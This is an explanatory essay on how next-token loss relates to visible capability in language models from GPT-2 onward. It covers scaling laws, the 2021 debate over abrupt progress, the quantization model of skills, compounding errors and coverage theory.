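# Does lower next-token loss make language models visibly more capable? The evidence from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and after

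## What next-token loss measures, and the question it raises about the GPT models

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, which include GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and their successors. Each was first trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Researchers measure how well a model does this by its loss, which is its average prediction error. Loss falls smoothly as developers use bigger models, more text and more computing power. Yet many people who used the GPT models had the impression that each could do things its predecessor couldn't. It isn't obvious how a smooth fall in average error would produce such new abilities, or whether it did.

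### Tokens and the loss

A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word with the space before it, sometimes a fragment of a rarer word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 96 gigabytes of web text contained about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens. That is roughly 1.4 tokens per word and just over four bytes (about four characters in English) per token.

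At each position the model spreads a probability of 1 over the whole vocabulary. The loss depends only on the share that went to the token that actually came next. Take the negative logarithm of that share and average over all T tokens of the text:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle" and continues with " on the stove", and a model gives the three new tokens the probabilities below.

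| Token | Probability | Bits (−log₂ p) | Nats (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| " on" | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| " the" | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 |
| " stove" | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.386 |

Bits and nats measure the same quantity, using logarithms to base 2 and base e respectively; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats. Here it is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A model with no knowledge, which would assign equal probability to all 50,257 tokens, would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

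If a second model doubles the probability of " stove" to 1/4 and changes nothing else, its loss drops to 1.67 bits. If a third model doubles the probability of " the" instead, its loss also drops to 1.67 bits. The second model has learned something about kitchens and the third something about grammar, but their average losses are identical. This example shows most of the difficulty in inferring a model's abilities from its loss.

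### When two losses are comparable

Some text is much easier to predict than other text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report that their model Chinchilla had a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. Gopher, an earlier model four times Chinchilla's size, had losses only 0.04 and 0.03 higher on those two sets. Because the difference between the texts was about twenty times the difference between the models, a comparison of two models needs to use the same text for both.

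A fair comparison of two models' losses also needs text that was in neither model's training data. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla, which had four times as much training data as Gopher, may have trained on more of the test passages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, leaves out the standard tests built on Wikipedia because GPT-3's training data contained them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's loss on the company's private code.

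Per-token loss also depends on the tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens. A longer token carries more information and is harder to guess. If two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, but one uses tokens averaging 4.2 bytes and the other uses tokens averaging 3 bytes, a loss of 2.00 nats per token for the first corresponds to 1.43 for the second, though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens gives about 0.69 bits per byte for both. Papers don't always do this, so per-token losses from different laboratories often can't be meaningfully compared.

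### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the scale of training. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind every GPT model, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). When only one resource was scarce, they found

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

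where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary, D is the number of training tokens, and C is well-spent computing power in petaflop/s-days (one of these is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations). These are power laws, straight lines on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenizer and, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, have no fundamental meaning. They also measured loss on text unlike the training text, such as books and Wikipedia, and found it higher by a roughly constant amount but falling in step. That matters here, since it suggests the gains weren't confined to quirks of one dataset.

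Taken literally these formulas go to zero, which can't be right, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. Hoffmann and colleagues put in a floor. From more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, in nats per token. To see where the terms come from, think of three predictors. An ideal one knows the true probabilities of the text, and its loss is E, the irreducible loss. The best possible transformer with N parameters does somewhat worse, by A/N^α, because it is too small to represent everything. The transformer that a developer actually gets, after one pass over D tokens, does worse again, by B/D^β, because training stopped after finitely many steps on a finite sample. The last two terms together are the excess loss. Theory for simpler cases led Hoffmann and colleagues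 to expect exponents near one half. The fitted ones are lower, so returns diminish faster than that theory would suggest.

The constants themselves have a history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published figure and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The published values fitted the points badly, partly because of rounding (cutting β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens) and partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The refit is the better guide, although B is still very loosely pinned down, with a standard error of 1,293. Here is what it implies when a developer keeps to 20 training tokens per parameter, about the ratio that Chinchilla had:

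| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (nats) | Excess loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 0.06 | 6.5 |

Each row takes about a hundred times as much computing power as the row above it, and the last two take far more than the models in the fit. The total loss falls by 16%, then 8%, then 4%, so progress seems to be running out. The excess loss falls by more than half each time. Both descriptions are correct, because the first measures loss from zero and the second measures it from the floor.

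Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. For a run of GPT-3's dimensions, the older constants give an excess over the floor of 0.28 nats, and the newer ones give 0.19. The floor, E, also depends on the text and tokenizer. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of web pages and got an E of about 1.87. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why loss should follow a power law at all, so the laws should be treated as good empirical regularities rather than as results derived from a deeper theory.

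Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed about how to divide computing power between model size and training text. For ten times the computing power, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the text, while the 2022 paper recommended increasing both equally, by a little over three times each. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in attributing the conflict to matters of method, such as how researchers count parameters and how carefully they tune small models. Between the two papers, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the refitted formula, a model with GPT-3's parameter and token counts would reach a loss of 2.01 nats, and one with Chinchilla's would reach 1.97 with less than half the parameters, though nearly twice the compute. The comparison shows that parameter count is a poor stand-in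 for loss, although these aren't the real models' losses, since GPT-3 had its own text and tokenizer.

### The GPT models

Predicting text is the first stage of training, called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A developer may then add post-training, which is further training on instructions, graded tasks or human preferences. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and it no longer aims to reduce the loss on ordinary text.

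- GPT-2, February 2019. 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes training on 40 gigabytes of Internet text, which *BLiMP* (2019), a paper on testing models' grammar, estimated at 8 billion tokens. Base model.
- GPT-3, May 2020. 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. Base model.
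- GPT-3.5, 2022. The family behind the first version of ChatGPT that November. OpenAI gave no size or account of the training text. The chat version was post-trained.
- GPT-4, March 2023. OpenAI disclosed that it used public and licensed data, and withheld the size, the computing power and the make-up of the dataset. Post-trained with human feedback.
- GPT-4.5, February 2025. Size and training text again undisclosed. Post-trained.

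Only the first two entries have values of N and D to put into a formula. They are also the only pair that allows a clean comparison, because both are base models of nearly the same design and they differ in size by a factor of about 117. Comparing the GPT-3 of 2020 with the GPT-4 released to the public in 2023 means comparing a base model with a post-trained one, so lower loss explains at most part of the difference.

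The smooth trend in loss continued through GPT-3 and GPT-4. Brown and colleagues trained eight models in developing GPT-3 and found that the power law held for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only slight deviation. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the final loss accurately.

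### The argument of 2021

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano publicly debated how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky expects an abrupt arrival, while Christiano expects more continuous progress. In the discussion below the debate, Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI, posted a chart of each year's best perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text. GPT-3's perplexity was below the trend by the equivalent of perhaps one or two years of ordinary progress, which Barnett didn't find very shocking.

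The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thought the chart left out the important question of what a model can do. He argued that nobody could tell from the loss alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character would be useful, while one at 0.90 would be mostly useless and one at 0.95 a toy. As far as he knew, nobody before GPT-3 had used the curve to predict the size at which a model would start picking up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and nobody had predicted the loss at which a model could break into computers or support a large business. He also offered a reason why the curve might be smooth. If a model acquires hundreds or thousands of skills, each fairly suddenly and at its own point, their sum is still a gentle slope, so a smooth average is no evidence that the individual skills improve smoothly.

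He had made part of this case the year before in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that GPT-3's raw scores on the usual tests would not have led a reader to expect the range of what it could write. Yudkowsky used this point in his own argument that people care about milestones, and that they can't use a straight trend line to predict a milestone if nobody knows how to connect the two.

Barnett and Christiano replied that researchers also track reading comprehension, translation, question answering and human ratings, and can extrapolate those as well as perplexity. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the GPT-2 paper, had already plotted several such scores against model size. Barnett pointed to a Google chatbot whose replies were rated by people for how sensible and specific they were, and the ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He allowed that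 some abilities, perhaps arithmetic, might behave differently, but expected them to be the exception. He found it a bit suspicious that the quantity said to jump was always hard to measure, and challenged people who think jumps are common to name a measurable one in advance and bet on it. Christiano offered to make his own predictions about benchmarks, revenue and jobs. He accepted that people were genuinely surprised by GPT-3, and thought the main lesson was that the trends had continued where pessimists had expected them to break.

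The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Gwern's complaint is that nobody knew in advance which abilities would come with which loss, but an ability can be unforeseen and still grow gradually. Barnett's claim is about the shape of the curves. Even if he is right about every curve anyone has drawn, that doesn't help predict an ability nobody has thought to measure. Still, the request for a bet is a fair challenge, because if people who expect jumps can't name one beforehand, it is hard to tell whether they have a theory or are just often surprised.

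Sixteen months later, the GPT-4 report provided something close to a test. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and registered the predictions before training ended. They were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group of problems. This supports the view that task scores can be extrapolated. But the method worked only on problems that the smaller models could solve at least once in a great many attempts, and OpenAI left the fifteen hardest out of the forecast groups. Gwern's challenge was about abilities that smaller models don't show even that rarely, and OpenAI acknowledges in the report that "Certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

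### Three questions in one

The argument is difficult partly because it combines several questions. One is whether lower loss makes models more capable. It could do so even if nobody can predict which ability will appear next. The good evidence that it does comes from models that differ in loss and as little else as possible, which rules out most comparisons between famous products.

Whether ability arrives in jumps is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether ability is plotted against release date, loss, or compute. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and GPT-3 fifteen months apart. Even if ability improved smoothly between them, someone who saw only those two models would see a leap. Testing whether an ability jumps with respect to loss or compute requires the models in between, such as the smaller ones that Brown and colleagues trained alongside GPT-3.

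The remaining question is whether people can see the difference. They might miss a real difference if they ask for something the weaker model already did well. They might also notice a large difference that has little to do with loss, since a model post-trained to answer politely and at length makes a very different impression from a base model that wanders off topic. But if Gwern was right about GPT-3, people reading samples can sometimes see things that the standard tests of the day leave out, so their impressions should count as evidence about ability alongside test scores.

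## What theory says a small fall in loss can and cannot imply

By the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 100 billion parameters to a trillion takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss by 0.08 nats per token. There are good theoretical reasons to think a fall this small could bring abilities anyone would notice, but also to think it might not.

### The last bits

Gwern's case for the hopeful view, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, starts from the order in which a model learns. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to about 5 bits, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to a little under 3. The output is still gibberish at this point. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, after which each tenth of a bit takes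 longer to learn and concerns something subtler.

One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader would notice "he" in place of "she", but a model that gives the two pronouns equal probability loses only one bit over the whole sentence compared with a model that is sure of the right one. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 0.014 bits per character, or about 0.04 nats per token, in line with Gwern's figure of under 0.02 bits per character. Most text doesn't require this choice in every sentence, so the average difference is smaller still. Some mistakes take a longer memory to avoid, such as describing somebody as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. Gwern estimates that these add less than 0.0001 bits per character to the loss.

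He took human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character, which left the models of the time more than 0.4 bits behind. Since they had already learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, he reasoned that the remaining gap must consist of harder things, such as cause and effect, common sense and what other people are planning. He summed this up as "the last bits are deepest". He compared it to how people differ from one another. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, but people differ in rare decisions, and a single one of these can lead to jail.

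The pronoun example shows that the size of a fall in loss is a poor measure of its importance, since an ability that every reader would notice can lower the loss by only a hundredth of a bit. But another fall of the same size may not reflect any such ability. If the whole 0.08 nats came from solving puzzles like Janelle's, it would be enough to settle two coin-flip questions in every sentence of that length, a striking change. It could also come from slightly better guesses at street names and the wording of cookie notices. Gwern raised similar doubts. Learning the subtle patterns might have required more text than exists, or a model might have kept absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. He had long thought the argument logically sound but unconvincing, and he changed his mind because GPT-3 worked.

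The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, or nost (2021), accepted most of this argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* but rejected its conclusion. Even if a model at the lowest possible loss would have most human abilities, we wouldn't know how much ability each affordable increase in computing power would add. Making a model noticeably smarter might take one more order of magnitude of computing power, or a hundred. In the worst case, all the interesting abilities appear only when loss is so close to its minimum that the remaining difference is too small to tell apart from sampling noise. This is plausible because Gwern's ten-thousandth of a bit per character is only about 0.0003 nats per token. If two models' losses on a single token typically differ by half a nat in either direction, a test needs around 3 million tokens before the noise in the average difference shrinks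 to that size.

The argument therefore needs evidence about the rate, and in 2020 that evidence was the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern estimated that the loss had roughly halved over that step, from 3.3 to 1.73, but this appears to mix units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, so it is in bits, while the formula behind the 1.73 gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the two figures also come from different text. If GPT-3 was much more capable, the improvement came with a smaller fall in loss than Gwern thought, which strengthens his case.

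nost wasn't sure about the "if", and suspected that larger models mostly made more reliable what small ones could already do. There was also a complaint about method. A test that poses its task through a prompt measures two things at once: whether the model can do the task, and whether it can guess which task the prompt's writer has in mind. Larger models improve at both, and people tend to credit the whole improvement to the former. nost published the piece as an abandoned draft and no longer stood by all of it, but the point about rates doesn't depend on the rest.

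### How long a model could pass for human

Barnett, whose perplexity chart featured in the 2021 dispute, later looked for a way to interpret loss without guessing which abilities come with each value. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a human's.

They assume that a model is competent at a task if its work can't be distinguished from that of competent humans. If no expert can tell a model's research papers from those of good scientists, the papers can't have any defect that matters, because the expert could use the defect to spot them. A model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from humans, just as a program can be excellent at Go and play nothing like a human. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the training that a task requires. Sempere (2023),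 in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, likewise says that passing off a code repository as an expert's work would be sufficient but not necessary proof that a model can program.

The calculation runs as follows. Let p be the true distribution of human text and q the model's. Then

loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the text, the part that nobody can predict. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over tokens that humans wrote. If the fitted floor of the scaling law equals the entropy, the excess loss is exactly this divergence per token.

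Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both distributions and reads a text one token at a time, starting from even odds on whether a human or the model wrote it. By Bayes' rule each token multiplies the odds of a human author by p/q for that token. On a logarithmic scale, each human token therefore adds D(p‖q) to the judge's confidence, on average. Odds of 100 to 1 take ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence, so

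tokens needed ≈ 4.6 / excess loss

At an excess loss of 0.3 nats the judge needs about 15 tokens, and at 0.03 about 150. No other method of judging could get there sooner on average. People are slower than this, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow for it with a constant "slowdown" factor. Here are the results for the four models in the earlier table, with 50 as an example of the factor:

| Parameters | Excess loss (nats) | Tokens, ideal judge | Tokens, judge 50 times slower |
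|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 6 | 320 |
| 10 billion | 0.31 | 15 | 740 |
| 100 billion | 0.14 | 33 | 1,600 |
| 1 trillion | 0.06 | 77 | 3,800 |

Read this way, the last step looks much less like stagnation, because the length over which the imitation holds more than doubles. But under the refitted formula, every tenfold increase in that length still takes about 400,000 times the computing power.

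The method gives only very loose forecasts, because neither the slowdown factor nor the length that matters is known. For AI that would transform the economy, Barnett and Besiroglu pooled guesses from colleagues at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The middle 70% ran from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and from about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens for the length. The generous ends of both ranges together give a required excess loss of 0.4 nats, which the 10-billion-parameter model in the table already beats, while the strict ends give 0.0003. To narrow the ranges, they proposed an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source. Barnett's plainer account, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, calls the framework very speculative and says it will most likely end up useless for forecasting.

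The loss gives the rate at which a judge gains evidence about who wrote a text only when the text is human. When the model wrote it, the rate is D(q‖p), an average over the tokens that the model writes. Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation contains both divergences, but a scaling law gives only the one for human text, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at every position, it reserves 1% of its probability for tokens no human would write there. On human text it gives each actual token 99% of the right probability, so its excess loss is only 0.01 nats, and a judge reading that text would need about 460 tokens to rule the model out. When the model writes, however, it produces an impossible token about once every 100 tokens, and a single one is enough for the judge to be certain. A second model has the opposite flaw and gives a billionth of the right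 probability to some rare kind of token that makes up 1% of human text. Its excess loss is 0.2 nats, twenty times as high, yet its own writing looks almost normal and is only slightly less varied. People who try out a chatbot read text the model wrote, so what they notice can differ a good deal from what the loss would suggest. One error can also lead to more, because the model then has to continue a passage unlike anything in its training data, and its loss on human text doesn't measure how well it will do that.

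A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the floor of a scaling law is specific to one model design and training method, so it may not equal the entropy of language. Barnett agreed that the two could differ, for instance because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In that case the divergence is larger than the excess loss, and the lengths in the table are too long. The commenter also pointed out that losses on web pages may not carry over to scientific papers, and that an important new paper is by definition not a typical sample of old ones.

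### Sudden skills under a smooth curve

Gwern suggested in 2021 that many sudden gains might add up to a gradual fall in loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out conditions under which the sum follows a power law, as in the scaling laws.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" supposes that predicting text draws on a long list of separate skills, or "quanta", such as a fact, a rule of grammar or a small algorithm. In this model, a language model either has a quantum or lacks it, and larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful. Usefulness follows a power law, in which the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive number α.

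In the simplest version each token depends on a single quantum, and the loss on that token is b without the quantum and a with it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that depend on quanta it hasn't reached. That share is the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over all k above n, up to a constant, and for large n it is proportional to 1/n^α. So

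L(n) − a ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model learns (n) is proportional to its number of parameters (N), so the loss falls as a power of N with the same exponent as for n.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083 for the Pythia models, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained at several sizes on the same text. At that value, the millionth quantum would matter for about one token in 40 million. Even if learning it cut the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats, the average loss would fall by only about a ten-millionth of a nat. That change would be too small to see on a loss curve, but someone who asked for that skill would find that a slightly larger model had it and the smaller one didn't.

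To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each required a small network to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The average loss followed a power law in network size, data and training time. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks.

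The results were less clear on real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million test tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the simple version of the theory predicts. On most, it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta, but it would also happen if there were no quanta and learning were gradual throughout, which Michaud and colleagues concede might be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be accidents of a single run.

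Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, address part of this worry. They trained a 124-million-parameter model of GPT-2's design five times, with different random starting points and data orderings, and measured the loss on a million unseen tokens at 222 points in each run. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens sometimes dropped or rose suddenly. These jumps were surprisingly consistent across runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, as the quantization model would suggest. The early stages also resemble Gwern's account. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the output was "the", commas and full stops. The models' predictions then resembled simple word-pair statistics before they drew on longer contexts. But these jumps occurred during the training of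 one small model, so they are not direct evidence of jumps between models of different sizes. The sudden rises in loss are also hard to reconcile with the simple form of the theory, in which a quantum, once learned, stays learned.

The theory's predicted exponents also don't always match the fitted ones. If a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent. Yet the data exponent is larger in both the laws that Kaplan's group fitted and the refitted Chinchilla formula, though not in the original Chinchilla formula. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model in which skills are learned one after another and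 the step and parameter exponents are equal, but it doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

Researchers still build on the idea. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula in which parameters and the amount of distinct text jointly limit how many quanta a model can learn. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so a larger model helps less when text is scarce. According to the overview of recent work in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), splitting the loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that are hidden in the average, and language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that need them. This last finding fits a hierarchy of skills better than a single list ordered by frequency.

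If something like the quantization model is right, an ability that relies on one quantum, or on several close together in the list, will appear suddenly, while one that relies on many quanta scattered along the list will improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues add that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, though so far this is more a research plan than a working method. They tried to find quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the model's parameters in training. Many of the groups made sense, including one whose tokens all continued a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, and the theory predicts −1.08, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the rough agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

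### How small errors compound

Small improvements can also lead to large ones without hidden skills, because most useful work takes many steps and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never repairs an error, then it gets all n steps right with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
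|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column gives the task length n at which p^n equals one half, which is n = ln 0.5 / ln p. When p is close to 1, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

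*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the same formula that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. For the length of task a model completes half the time to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its success per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. A test of single steps would therefore show smaller and smaller gains while that length kept doubling.

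If a model writes by sampling tokens from its own probabilities, the chance that it writes one particular answer word for word is e raised to minus its total loss on that answer, whether or not the steps are independent. For a 200-token answer, lowering the average loss from 0.02 to 0.01 nats per token raises that chance about sevenfold, from 1.8% to 13.5%. Many different wordings are usually correct, so the chance of some correct answer is higher. The calculation also uses the loss on correct answers to the task, which may change quite differently from the loss on web text.

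The formula p^n can underestimate how often a model completes long tasks, because mistakes tend to cluster and some can be corrected. If a model gets every step right on half of all tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Correcting mistakes matters more than clustering. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those errors in time does as well as one with an error rate of 0.1%.

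Sinha and colleagues tested how models depart from the formula. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All the models in the main experiment except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy would have to be as low as about 95.5% per turn to produce that many failures, so the model's accuracy must have dropped after the first step.

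Part of the drop came from the growing length of the conversation. To test whether the models' own mistakes also contributed, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history at different rates and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy. Because training rewards likely continuations, a history full of errors may well make further errors more likely, which is another way for errors to compound.

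"Thinking" models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer, didn't have this weakness. They also did much better in a separate test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Frontier models that had to answer directly managed six at most. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial, so the exact numbers matter less than where the gains came from. Within a family, bigger models kept going for longer, with no sign of diminishing returns over the three or four sizes available, which supports the compounding argument. But the largest improvement came from post-training and from letting the model write out its work, neither of which requires a lower loss on ordinary text.

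### What an average can guarantee

A low loss guarantees some ability if it occurs at the token that decides the task. Many classification tasks amount to predicting one token. To classify a film review as favourable or not, for example, one can append "In short, the film was" and compare the model's probabilities for "good" and "bad". By Pinsker's inequality, if the excess loss at that position is δ nats, the model's probability for any set of continuations is within √(δ/2) of the true probability. With δ = 0.02, the error is at most 10 percentage points.

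The guarantee is weak because developers report the loss over all text. If positions like this one make up a thousandth of all tokens, an overall excess of 0.06 nats is compatible with an excess of up to 60 nats at those positions, so the theorem gives no useful bound there. To be sure of the 10 points, the overall excess would have to be below 0.00002 nats. The guarantee is real but only takes effect extremely close to the floor, which is nost's objection in mathematical form. In practice models learn common tasks long before that, for reasons that the average alone doesn't capture. The "true probability" of a word is also only how often people would write it, and people are often wrong. As nost observed, predicting text well therefore includes working out which mistakes the writer is likely to make and reproducing them.

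Because loss is an average, it can also be a poor guide to how well a model will perform after post-training. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from several earlier findings that a base model with lower loss doesn't always become a better model after post-training. It studies a simple stand-in for post-training called Best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers to a question and a checker keeps the best. This works only if the model gives good answers enough probability that at least one turns up in N tries.

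Two models can have the same average loss, yet which one is more capable can depend on how many tries they get at each question. Suppose each question has one correct answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 13.5% every time, a loss of 2 nats. Model B is certain of the correct answer on 90% of the questions and gives it a probability of two in a billion on the rest, where its loss is 20 nats, so its average loss is also 2 nats. With one try per question, A gets 13.5% right and B gets 90%. With 20 tries A gets 94.5% right, and with 100 it gets nearly all of them right, while B stays at 90%.

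Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile at N as the fraction of answers drawn from the data to which the model gives less than about 1/N of their true probability, so lower is better. In the example, at N = 20, it is zero for A and 10% for B. They prove that Best-of-N works when this profile is good and can't work when it is bad. Excess loss averages the logarithm of the ratio of true probability to model probability, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio exceeds about N.

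The average loss puts only a weak limit on coverage. The profile at N can be no larger than D/(ln N − 1), where D is the excess loss summed over a whole answer, so D grows with length. For an answer of 200 tokens with 0.1 nats of excess loss per token, D is 20, and bringing the limit down to 10% would take about e^201 tries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sampling long answers and picking the best plainly can work in practice, so coverage must often be better than this limit guarantees.

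The main theorem of Chen and colleagues helps explain why. It shows that training on next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage sooner than low excess loss, and without the penalty for length. Suppose a coin comes up heads once in a thousand throws on average, and a model has seen 500 throws, all tails. The best fit to this data gives heads a probability of zero. The expected excess loss is then infinite, because heads will eventually come up. The coverage profile is only one in a thousand, because the model is badly wrong about a thousandth of the cases and nearly right about the rest. A model can therefore have a very high average loss and still be fine for almost every purpose.

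When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, divergence from the data fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted whether any of N attempts would succeed better than divergence did. Comparing saved versions of the model with one another also led to better choices than picking the version with the lowest divergence. The task was small and artificial, and the theorems assume that some model of the chosen type could match the data exactly and that the data contains good answers reasonably often. Coverage is also hard to measure on ordinary text because nobody knows the true probabilities, so Chen and colleagues devised substitutes that a developer can compute.

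## Controlled training runs: do models with equal loss perform equally?

In theory, two models with the same average loss could differ widely in ability. To check, researchers train many models under known conditions and measure each one's loss on validation text, a fixed set of passages kept out of training. They then give every model the same downstream tasks, which test something other than text prediction, such as answering exam questions. If loss alone determines the score, all the models will lie on one curve in a plot of score against loss.

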